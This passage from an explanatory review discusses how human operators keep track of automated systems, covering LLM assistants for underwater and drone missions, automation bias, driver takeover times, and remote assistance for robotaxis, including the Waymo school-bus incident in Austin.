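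The experiments as a whole favour transparency more clearly than the awareness results alone do. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, in which transparency greatly improved accuracy, moderately improved speed and increased awareness. It also made people depend more on the automation, which is useful when the advice is good. But *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that in some research, transparency made people less accurate because they became too inclined to agree with the machine.

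*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (2026) describes an experiment that directly compared kinds of explanation in a changing spaceflight simulation. It measured awareness alongside performance, workload, trust and preference. Measuring awareness matters because people can follow good advice accurately without knowing much about the situation. Future trials should also record how often operators check the readings for themselves, since the nuclear crews checked less when they could see what the agent was doing.

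## What changes when a language model writes the messages, and what if they are wrong?

Newer assistants replace templates like MIRIAM's with a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model writes each message from scratch, so it can answer questions that no programmer anticipated, but it can also produce a fluent sentence that the vehicle's data do not support.

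*A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (Celi, Zacchini and Ferri, 2026) explains why operators might still want a language model's help. During a sea trial, a program may restart, the acoustic link may weaken and the sonar that tracks the seabed may lose its lock. Each problem is manageable alone, but when they occur together, the operator has to work out which came first and what it caused, using several logs whose entries arrive at different times. Celi and colleagues, who work at a NATO research centre in Italy, think a language model could write a short chronology and rank the likely causes. They base this on experience at sea and report no experiment.

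### From telemetry to an answer

Suppose an operator asks, "Has vehicle 2 had any trouble since noon?" A typical assistant handles the question in four steps:

1. The software gives the model the question, the earlier conversation and a list of tools, which are small programs that can fetch a reading or search a log.
2. The model writes a request for a tool, such as a search of vehicle 2's alarms since noon.
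3. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. It may also retrieve passages from a manual or an old mission report.
4. The model either requests another tool or writes the answer.

*RAIDER* (2025) describes a loop of this kind for explaining robot faults. The surrounding software issues a warning if the model requests a tool that does not exist. It also warns if the model gives a final answer while a request is still pending, since the model may have made up the result. *LEO-RobotAgent* (2025) connects a similar loop to ROS, a widely used system for passing messages between robot programs, and to a web page that works like an ordinary chatbot.

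The tools return exact readings, but the model still writes the sentence, so a number can be right in the database and wrong in the reply. This is the main difference from a template:

| | Fixed templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Questions and events the programmers anticipated | Almost any wording, and summaries of mixed logs |
| Delay | Almost none | Often seconds, and longer with several tool calls |
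| Repeatability | The same data give the same sentence | Wording and sometimes content can vary |
| Unsupported statements | Only if a reading or rule is wrong | Possible even when every reading is right |

In *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026), models correctly answered 97.9% of questions about how the parts of a robot's software exchange data. But 297 of the 300 wrong answers came from one type of question, and 108 of the 132 questions of that type got at least one wrong answer. An operator who often needed that kind of answer would find the assistant much less reliable than its average suggests. In at least two of the other three wrong answers, models listed connections that were not in the data.

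Delay matters less for a slow vehicle. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a pilot's typed request into a flight plan in under three seconds, a negligible delay for a submarine that reports every 12 hours.

Repeatability is harder to achieve. *Bridging Thought and Action* (2026) reports tests in which robot agents attempted the same task 20 times. With a basic set-up, they succeeded in 8 to 17 runs, depending on the model. Giving the models a lasting scratchpad and restricting how they carried out their plans raised the range to between 15 and 18.

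Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026) show in *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* how an unsupported statement can arise without a faulty sensor. They asked three models whether an underwater vehicle could map a structure in 3D and then test its anodes, the metal parts that protect it from corrosion. The vehicle had no mechanical arm, so it could do only the mapping. Each model judged the mission five times with a list of the capabilities each job required and five times without it.

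| Correct verdicts on the partly possible mission | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 100% | 40% |
| Llama3 | 80% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 | 20% | 0% |

Without the list, every model sometimes declared the whole mission possible. Even when a model correctly concluded that the vehicle could do only part of the mission, it named the wrong missing component. But when the vehicle could do everything, Llama3 scored 60% with the list and 100% without it.

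These were small models running on a laptop, so the strongest current models may well do better. Five attempts also give only a rough percentage. The operator can approve or edit each tool request before the vehicle acts, which can stop a wrong action, but an operator who believes the vehicle has an arm may approve a request to use it.

### Did the new studies measure awareness?

*Chat with UAV* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes UAV-GPT, which uses one language-model agent to plan a drone's task and another to carry it out. The second agent writes code or calls tools such as obstacle avoidance. Sixty people with professional experience of drones or robots watched clips of completed tasks and chose the system they preferred.

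Twenty participants compared UAV-GPT with a conventional ground station and chose it in 55 of 100 comparisons, which could easily be chance. It lost 13 to 11 on complex tasks that needed tools, which the researchers attributed to the language model's delay. The other 40 participants compared it with two simpler language-model systems and chose it 95 times out of 200. Tests without these participants measured task success and energy use. The study did not measure awareness, and the participants never supervised a drone.

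Other recent studies had people use the systems but measured different things. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) reports workload and usability ratings from people directing groups of robots. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) reports ratings of workload and of how reliable, predictable and clear an assistant seemed. In *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a language model talk to 40 drivers in an automated car on a test track, and studied their alertness through sleepiness ratings, video and interviews.

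*Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) directly compared a language-model robot with a scripted one, and also relied on ratings. People rated their confidence at 5.6 with the language-model robot and 4.4 with the scripted one, but usability did not differ significantly. They complained of delays and inappropriate answers from the language model, and of repetition from the script.

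Two studies came closer to testing awareness. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a sea trial in which five participants took over from a real uncrewed vessel. They discussed awareness in interviews, but nobody tested it. In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026), people searched for victims in a simulation with advice from a language model. With the advice, they rescued more victims per step, but not more in total. Their eye movements showed that they also looked more at the chat and less at the scene, but did not show what they knew. Experts seemed to keep checking the scene for themselves, while novices relied more on the advice.

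Researchers can still use freeze probes with modern interfaces. *FleetScape* (2026) used them to test pilots supervising drones through a mixed-reality display with no language model. Pilots' perception, comprehension and projection of the drones' status all declined when the fleet grew beyond five. None of the language-model studies described here tested operators this way. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) reports 255 simulated missions with no human participants, and presents its implications for operators as hypotheses.

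This is typical of the wider field. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?*, reviewed 86 studies and found that most were exploratory and mainly evaluated task performance and user experience.

Experience from routine use is also limited. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (Chen, Que and colleagues, 2025) examined 74 papers on language models and drones, of which 26% covered summaries or reports and 20% covered chatbots. It also surveyed 52 developers. About 40% had tried to use a language model in a drone project, and only 19% of teams had deployed one. Some who had not tried said that existing technology was good enough or that language models performed too poorly.

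### Why people accept a wrong message

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output without checking it against other evidence. It can lead people to act on bad advice or to overlook a problem because the aid did not report it. In a 1992 flight simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters followed the advice despite conflicting instrument readings, while a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

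The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of the same bias with newer AI tools, including those for medical diagnosis, although the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A chat format may not protect against it. Amiot, Charoy and Dinet found that people followed a chatbot's advice 64% of the time and a human's advice 31% of the time.

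Zaroukian, Bakdash and colleagues (2017), in *Automation Bias with a Conversational Interface*, studied whether people notice when a chat agent has misread their words. The 161 participants walked around a building, looked at posters and typed what they learned into a phone. The agent, which was not a language model, translated each report into a restricted form of English that both people and computers could read. The participant then accepted or rejected it.

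One person typed "solver" instead of "silver" when saying which room a zebra was in, and the agent proposed creating a room called "solver". Another wrote that the lion did not play sport, and the agent proposed a sport named "does not play". If the person accepted a translation like this, the invented room or sport entered the database and could cause further misreadings.

Ten teams took part. In the five online teams, everyone could see a shared dashboard that updated as reports came in. Members of the five offline teams saw only their own reports until the end.

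| | Offline | Online | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,330 | 1,152 | 2,482 |
| Misreadings by the agent | 65 | 119 | 184 |
| Misreadings accepted | 28 (43%) | 77 (65%) | 105 (57%) |
| Correct readings accepted | 97% | 96% | 96% |

About 92% of the agent's readings were correct, and people accepted more than half of the wrong ones. They rejected wrong readings far more often than correct ones, but their checking reduced the error rate only from 7.4% of all reports to 4.5% of accepted reports. They also rejected 81 correct readings.

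Zaroukian and her colleagues suggest that people accepted mistakes because the agent was usually right, or because they did not understand its restricted English. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it had no version in which the agent was wrong more often. The shared dashboard may have increased trust or distracted people. The online results were also less independent than the analysis assumes. For example, one person accidentally created something called "eats", which caused teammates' reports to be misread.

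The researchers took the accepted errors as a sign that some users had lost awareness, but they did not test awareness separately. They also counted a translation as a misreading only if it contained an unfamiliar word or phrase. A translation that put the zebra in the wrong existing room would have counted as correct, so the agent's true accuracy may have been lower than reported.

Participants in this experiment had just seen the poster and typed the report themselves, so they were unusually well placed to spot a mistake. Someone reading a summary of a submarine's last six hours has seen none of the events and would probably catch fewer errors, although a language model's ordinary English might be easier to check than the agent's restricted English.

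### Four ways a message can mislead

Suppose an operator returns to a submarine mission at 14:00, and the last data arrived at 13:20. The assistant gives the operator four pieces of information, and each leads to a wrong conclusion for a different reason.

| Fault | Message | The facts | Can the operator detect it from the chat alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | "The compass calibration succeeded." | The log shows that it ran out of time. | Only if another message contradicts it |
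| Stale statement | "The vehicle is 1.5 km from the shipping lane." | The position is 40 minutes old. | Only if the chat shows the age of the reading |
| Omission | "Leg 4 is complete and the photographs are saved." | The height sensor also cut out three times. | No |
| Misreading by the operator | "The battery will last six hours at the present speed." | This is true, but the operator forgets the condition about speed. | Yes, by rereading it |

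An operator who believes the calibration succeeded may order a long run, as the Southampton team did. The operator cannot tell from the message alone that it is false. Asking the assistant whether it is sure may not help, because it may rely on its earlier reply instead of searching the log again.

The position was correct when the vehicle sent it. At 0.7 metres per second, though, the vehicle could have travelled 1,680 metres in 40 minutes, so it might already be in the shipping lane and about to surface among ships.

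Everything in the progress report is true, but an operator who wants sharper photographs may now send the vehicle closer to the seabed even though its height sensor is unreliable. A template would omit the sensor every time, so operators could learn to check it themselves. A language model might mention such a fault in one summary and leave it out of the next, so operators who had seen it reported before could take its absence to mean there is no fault.

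The battery message is accurate and complete. Suppose the vehicle has 240 watt-hours left and is 14 km from its recovery point. It uses 20 watts for its sensors and computers and 20 watts for propulsion, so it can travel for six hours and cover about 15 km. The operator, thinking there are six hours to spare at any speed, tells it to go a quarter faster, which nearly doubles the propulsion power:

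new propulsion power = 20 × 1.25³ ≈ 39 watts

time left = 240 ÷ (20 + 39) ≈ 4.1 hours

distance = 4.1 hours × 0.875 m/s ≈ 12.8 km

The vehicle stops more than a kilometre short. This is the only one of the four faults that the operator can always find in the chat, because the sentence includes the condition they missed. But an operator who thinks they have understood the sentence has no reason to reread it. The interface could catch the mistake by calculating the new range before sending the order.

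### Fluent answers and misplaced confidence

People are poor at judging from an answer's wording whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The questions were multiple-choice exam questions or trivia, and most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects.

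The researchers scored how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every right answer got a higher confidence rating than every wrong one. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6, so the explanations failed to convey much of the information in those probabilities about which answers were right.

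Longer explanations increased people's confidence but did not help them spot errors. People scored 0.54 with long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, and 0.57 with answers of about nine words that gave no reasons. The models are now old, but the result is about how people respond to text, and better writing may not make errors easier to see.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports a larger experiment with 1,364 participants, who answered questions before and after seeing a model's answer. Some also saw the model's confidence in that answer.

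| What people saw | Accuracy, before and after | Confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% |
| The answer and the model's confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% |

The answers made people more accurate, but raised their confidence even more. When people saw only the answer, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 4 percentage points to 9. When they also saw the model's confidence, it grew from 6 points to 15. An operator in this position would make somewhat better decisions on average, but be less inclined to check them.

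Familiar wording may increase trust too. In *The Dangers of trusting Stochastic Parrots*, Chiesurin, Dimakopoulos and colleagues found that people preferred and trusted systems with certain conversational habits, such as repeating the user's own words. This might make an error like the "solver" room especially easy to accept, because the agent was repeating what the person had typed.

### Which remedies match which faults?

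*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) warns that users find it harder to trace and verify information once agents have retrieved and transformed it. Linking each statement to the raw data could help operators spot false statements. An operator who clicked on the false statement "The compass calibration succeeded" would see the log entry showing that the calibration had timed out.

But the operator has to click the link, and people in Bogg's drone experiment opened fewer pages of details when they heard spoken advice. Displaying the log entry automatically before an order that depends on it, such as a 90 km run, would be safer. Links do little for omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to link from. They could fail completely if a model on the vehicle decides what to transmit, which Celi and colleagues suggest for coping with limited bandwidth. The operator on shore then cannot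 inspect what the model left out until the vehicle returns.

Timestamps are a simple way to help supervisors notice stale statements. The time should come directly from the data record, not from the language model, and a summary that combines readings of different ages needs a time for each. The interface could also show how far the vehicle may have moved since its last reported position. Timestamps do not correct false statements, and a recent time may make a false statement look more trustworthy.

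Stating uncertainty can help people judge an answer, but only if the stated uncertainty is accurate. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure". When the researchers selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's confidence better matched whether the model's answers were correct. People's own answers did not become more accurate, probably because they had no other source of knowledge. Such a warning is more useful to an operator who can check the answer by sending a test command or opening a log.

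A model's stated confidence may be misleading, though. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models judged the reliability of an answer less accurately when it appeared as their own than when it appeared to come from the user. Designers might therefore get better estimates by having a model assess each draft message as if someone else had written it, but they would still need to check those estimates against real mission data. The estimates also would not show whether a message had left out something important.

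An independent alarm channel is the best protection against omissions. Simple rules check the vehicle's readings and send any alarm directly to the operator, whether or not the language model mentions the problem. The three sensor failures would then trigger an alarm even though the summary left them out. The drone system described by Yuan and colleagues also keeps monitoring separate from the language model, which only interprets the pilot's instructions. A safety pilot watches position, fuel and engine readings on another screen and can intervene.

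Suppose summaries omit 10% of serious faults and alarms miss 5%. If these failures are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the faults. But the two channels often depend on the same sensors. If the alarm rules don't flag a bad compass reading because it is in the normal range, the language model probably won't flag it either. Alarms, like templates, also cover only the faults that somebody wrote rules for in advance, and setting a low threshold will bring back the problem of false alarms.

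## How fast can an alert bring back someone who was not watching?

An alarm can alert an operator to a problem, but the operator still has to work out what is happening before acting. Researchers have timed this most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves until they meet a situation they cannot handle. The car then issues a takeover request, which is an alert for the driver to resume control. Drivers in experiments usually act within about three seconds, but they need considerably longer to understand the traffic around them.

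### From the alert to the wheel

Suppose a driver is reading a tablet while the car travels along a motorway at 100 km/h. A crash blocks the lane 194 metres ahead, and the car issues a takeover request seven seconds before it would hit the wreck. The driver notices the alert, looks up, puts down the tablet and grasps the wheel. They then have to spot the wreck, find a gap in the next lane, judge how fast the cars behind are closing, and decide whether to brake or steer.

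Takeover time usually runs from the request to the driver's first press of a pedal or turn of the wheel, which may come before the driver has finished these checks. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. In that time, the car in the example would travel 76 metres, leaving the driver about 4.3 seconds to avoid the crash.

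Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same studies:

| Difference between conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time to take over, compared with a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
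| A hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| A request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Any request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and anticipation each come from five or fewer studies. Holding a device matters so much partly because moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than noticing and processing the alert.

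Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model in which these effects multiply. For an urgent, audible request to someone doing a hands-free visual task on an empty road, it predicts 2.15 seconds. A handheld device multiplies this by 1.26 and nearby traffic by 1.20, so a driver with both would take:

2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.25 seconds

Drivers who have more time to take over often use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a slow takeover may be a careful one. Drivers may also take over quickly only because they have to swerve. EE World reports that Eriksson and Stanton found takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent.

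Averages also give little information about the slowest drivers, who are most likely to crash. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow a log-normal distribution, the lopsided curve typical of reaction times. About 2% of drivers would then take more than seven seconds and hit the wreck, even though the average driver would have four seconds to spare. The published averages may also be too low, because they exclude people who never reacted. Participants often did several takeovers, which made them faster, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

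On real roads, there may be no takeover request from which to measure a driver's response time. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that drivers of partly automated cars often step in on their own initiative, so it measures the time from the driver's first action to the automation's disengagement.

### Rebuilding the traffic scene

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness*, measured understanding separately from reaction. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, each 1 to 20 seconds long. After each clip, people placed the cars they had seen on a top-down view of the road and estimated each car's speed relative to their own.

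People placed the cars more accurately after watching longer clips, but this improvement levelled off at about 7 to 12 seconds. Their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. This makes sense because a glance shows where a car is, but judging its speed takes longer. Two cars 40 metres behind look the same in a single glance at the mirror, but one closing at 10 metres per second will arrive in four seconds, too soon for the driver to change lanes, while one closing at 2 metres per second will take 20.

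These people were already looking at the screen and had nothing else to do, so a driver looking up from a tablet might need longer. But a driver can make one safe lane change without knowing where every car is. Lu, Happee and de Winter later summarised the research as showing that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain awareness.

*Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over* describes a simulator study by researchers at SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute. It tested whether drivers looked for hazards that had not yet appeared, such as a pedestrian who might step out from behind a parked lorry. Fifty people played a game on a tablet during a drive of about 45 minutes. Those given four seconds' notice before they had to drive looked towards 29% of the possible hazards, compared with 47% for those given six. The extra two seconds clearly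 helped, but drivers still did not look towards most of the hazards.

*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared drivers who took over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a possible hazard with a group that drove by hand throughout. The drivers who took over needed at least eight seconds to anticipate hazards as well as the manual group. Eight seconds is about three times the average takeover time, so a driver can be in control of a car for five seconds or more without the awareness of someone who has been driving all along.

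A good takeover depends on more than awareness. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025), 57 people each did nine takeovers in a simulator, with varying traffic and memory tasks. Each request came seven seconds before a collision, as in the motorway example. Statistical models trained on 466 of the takeovers linked higher awareness to faster responses, especially reflexive ones. Spare capacity, meaning how far a driver's ability exceeded the demands of the moment, was more important for the quality of the takeover.

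An alert can direct a driver's attention to the road, but it can't make a difficult manoeuvre easier. However, the comparison between awareness and capacity is less clear than it looks, because Liang and colleagues measured both partly through drivers' own ratings, which may reflect how well the takeover went. Their awareness measure also included spare attention, which overlaps with spare capacity. The automation drove for only 30 to 60 seconds before each takeover request, so no driver had been away from the task for long.

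*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) separately reviews how much time drivers have to take over, how long they take and how well they perform. Designers who aim only for the shortest takeover time could encourage drivers to act before they understand the traffic.

### Warning earlier, and in words

One solution is to send two messages, the first asking the driver to look at the road and the second asking them to take over if necessary. In *Beyond mere take-over requests* (2019), Zhenji Lu and colleagues tested this in a simulator with 41 drivers. The first message came 12 seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian crossing. If people were crossing, a takeover request followed when the car was seven seconds away. On another drive, the same participants got only the takeover request.

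With the early message, drivers looked up at the road, responded faster to the takeover request, kept a larger safety margin and rated their workload lower. Looking at the road suggests that they were paying attention, but not that they understood the situation. The two-stage warning also gave them five more seconds, so the result supports warning earlier, but a single request 12 seconds ahead might have worked just as well. The advantage of two stages is that the driver doesn't have to take over at every crossing, although too many unnecessary first messages could teach drivers to ignore them.

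A car could also brief the driver aloud. In 2019, Jediah Clark, Neville Stanton and Kirsten Revell studied spoken handovers between drivers as a model for how an automated car might hand over control. The car could state the reason for the request, the speed limit and the position of nearby vehicles, and ask the driver to confirm each. The driver's answers might reveal that they had missed something.

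At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a 20-word spoken briefing takes eight seconds, which is longer than the whole warning in the motorway example. Spoken handovers are therefore better suited to planned changes, such as leaving a motorway. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2018 experiment with a 60-second countdown in which people took over after 19.8 seconds on average, which would leave time for a short conversation.

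The meta-analysis cannot show whether words work better than tones, because it counted both as sound. It found that takeover requests that indicated where the hazard was did not make takeovers faster, but Zhang and colleagues point out that such requests might still improve awareness. A fair test of a spoken briefing would compare drivers who hear it with drivers who get the same amount of time to look at the road in silence, by asking both groups about the traffic afterward.

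### Joining a trip halfway

An alert from a driverless car may go to someone hundreds of kilometres away who knows nothing about the trip. That person provides remote assistance, usually by answering a question or approving a path rather than by driving. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares its specialists to dispatchers who advise human drivers. The truck decides whether and how to follow their advice. If nobody answers, it is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway.

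Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, described its process in a letter to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Software assigns the request to a free agent who is certified for that kind of question.
3. The agent looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a path.
4. The car checks the advice against current conditions and either uses or rejects it.
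5. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from any car in the fleet.

A Waymo car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for an agent to answer a request, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. An exchange typically takes seconds. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo reported that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. Continuous monitoring would be impractical at that ratio, and Waymo says its agents do not do it. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says its staff monitor the fleet but give guidance only when a car requests it.

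An agent therefore starts with almost no awareness of the scene and has to build it mainly from video. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of physical sensation and surrounding sound among the main difficulties for remote operators. Someone in the car would feel it brake, notice a slope or hear a siren. They would also have seen the street for the last minute, so they might know that a stopped van had been there all along. Zoox says its staff can hear the sound picked up by the car and see its planned actions, which supplies some of the missing information.

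Transmission delay is a smaller problem when the agent only gives advice. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 35 centimetres in 250 milliseconds, but 14 metres in the ten seconds an agent might spend examining the scene and answering. So an answer can be out of date even with no transmission delay, and the car has to check whether the scene has changed.

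Designers also have to decide what to show at each stage of a handover. Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, asked nine experts to map the steps of a remote handover and rate 57 kinds of information for each step. They used the ratings to design one display that always showed the same information and another that showed less while the car drove itself. Thirty-six people tried both by clicking through photographs of about 50 metres of road. These participants rated usability and sorted the information by importance, but the method did not test how well they understood the scene.

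### Up to four requests at once

Colley and colleagues tested how people handle simultaneous requests for help from several cars. Twenty-three people, with an average age of 24 and no experience of remote operation, guided simulated cars through motorway road works. They had two minutes to deal with one, two, three or four requests. In different trials, they chose from paths the car suggested, clicked a series of points or drew the route with a mouse.

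| Average result | One request | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, out of 20 | 5.5 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 9.5 |
| Distance from lane centre, all cars added together | 168 | 355 | 566 | 686 |
| Distance from lane centre, averaged over the route | 100 | 117 | 134 | 125 |

When people had more requests to handle, they left cars waiting longer and left more requests unfinished. The total distance from the lane centre quadrupled, mostly because there were more cars to count. The average distance over the route rose by only about a quarter between one request and four. Extra requests therefore mainly made cars wait longer, although people also guided them somewhat less accurately.

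Choosing a suggested path worked best. Its workload score was 6.1, compared with 8.0 for clicking points and 9.7 for drawing, and cars spent less time waiting. The car had already done most of the planning, much as a yes-or-no question leaves the agent little to do. But the simulation always offered a usable path, so it didn't test whether people would notice when every suggestion was wrong.

Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be manageable, and favour two because they report that satisfaction was highest there. But lower scores on their scale mean greater satisfaction, and two requests scored higher than one, so satisfaction was actually lower with two requests than with one.

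The experiment did not measure awareness directly, but participants seemed to miss things. They spent only a few per cent of their time looking at the list of waiting requests, and one person asked for a way to make the cars reverse, which the system already allowed. The simulation had no transmission delay, and the participants were fresh, whereas Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

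### A school bus in Austin

The companies' main safety argument is that the car remains responsible for driving, so a person who answers a narrow question does not need a driver's awareness. An incident in Texas tested this argument, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published preliminary findings on it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

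Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

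The car had correctly stopped, and the question was about the right hazard. But it asked both whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could have meant either. As quoted by the NTSB, the question also did not mention that the car had stopped for the bus or that "No" would let it proceed. The agent had not seen the approach and may have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the signals were off. The NTSB has not said what the agent's screen showed, so a poor view or carelessness could also explain the mistake.

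A better message would separate the two questions, show a close-up of the stop arms and allow the answer "can't tell". It could also state the consequence of the answer, for example that the car will remain stopped unless the agent confirms that the signals are off. The agent would take a little longer to respond, but the delay is acceptable because waiting behind a school bus is not an emergency.

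The incident also shows a weakness in the claim that the car can reject bad advice. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that route. This works when the car itself detects the danger. In Austin, the car requested help with something it was uncertain about, so it had less basis for overruling the answer.

It could still have given weight to its own evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is 80% sure a bus's signals are active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

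(0.8 × 0.02) ÷ (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) ≈ 8%

Even with a very reliable agent, the car would have about a 1 in 13 chance of illegally passing a bus with children around it. If a second agent independently said "No" as well, the chance would fall to about 0.2%. But two agents looking at the same blurred picture would not be independent, so the car should send the second one a different view.

### A city of dark traffic lights

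A car can get a second opinion only when a human agent is free, and many cars may need help at the same time. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

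Fortune (2025) reported that the cut affected 130,000 homes and businesses and that some Waymos stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service and told its cars to pull over so it could return them to their depots in stages.

A simple calculation shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose 70 agents each need 20 seconds per request, so together they can answer 210 a minute. On a normal day with 100 requests a minute, there is plenty of spare capacity. If a power cut raises this to 300, the backlog grows by 90 a minute:

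backlog after 10 minutes = (300 − 210) × 10 = 900 requests

wait for the last car = 900 ÷ 210 ≈ 4.3 minutes

These request rates are invented, but the problem is general. A company can plan its staffing around average demand if cars need help independently of one another, but a power cut causes hundreds of cars to send the same request at once. Waiting cars then block intersections, which leads to more requests from other cars.

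The agents didn't lack awareness in the way the agent in Austin may have. Knowing that the power was out across the area would have resolved many of the cars' requests for confirmation. Waymo responded by giving the whole fleet information about outages so that cars could cross dark signals more decisively. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when the service was new, and was now adapting them to a larger fleet.

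Fewer requests would reduce the backlog but give people fewer chances to catch a mistake. A car that crosses without asking has to detect when an intersection is unusual, for example because a police officer is directing traffic. Waymo could keep the confirmation requests for those cases if its cars can reliably distinguish them from an ordinary dark signal.

### Who checks the companies' claims?

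Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. All seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not a useful measure, because cars resolve most of them without an answer. That is a reasonable objection to counting requests, but it does not apply to publishing how often an answer changed what a car did, or how often answers were wrong.

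The report treats the Austin incident as evidence against the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. One case shows that the safeguard can fail, but not how often. The report also raises the lack of a US driving licence and a slow connection as possible causes, but neither seems likely. The agent was in Michigan, while the staff without US licences that the report criticises work abroad. The bus was standing still, so a delay of a fraction of a second would have changed the agent's view of it very little.

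Delay matters more for Tesla, whose remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard on how much delay is safe for remote assistance. The companies' average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported Senator Edward J. Markey's demand for regulation at the end of March. His office promised a bill covering where agents work, their qualifications, transmission delay and reporting. Those rules could make agents better prepared, but they would not ensure that agents get enough context to answer a question.

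The NTSB may address that problem more directly, since it intends to issue safety recommendations. Its inquiry covers several Austin incidents, including some after Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to update their software. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that investigators added a case from 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 at the earliest.

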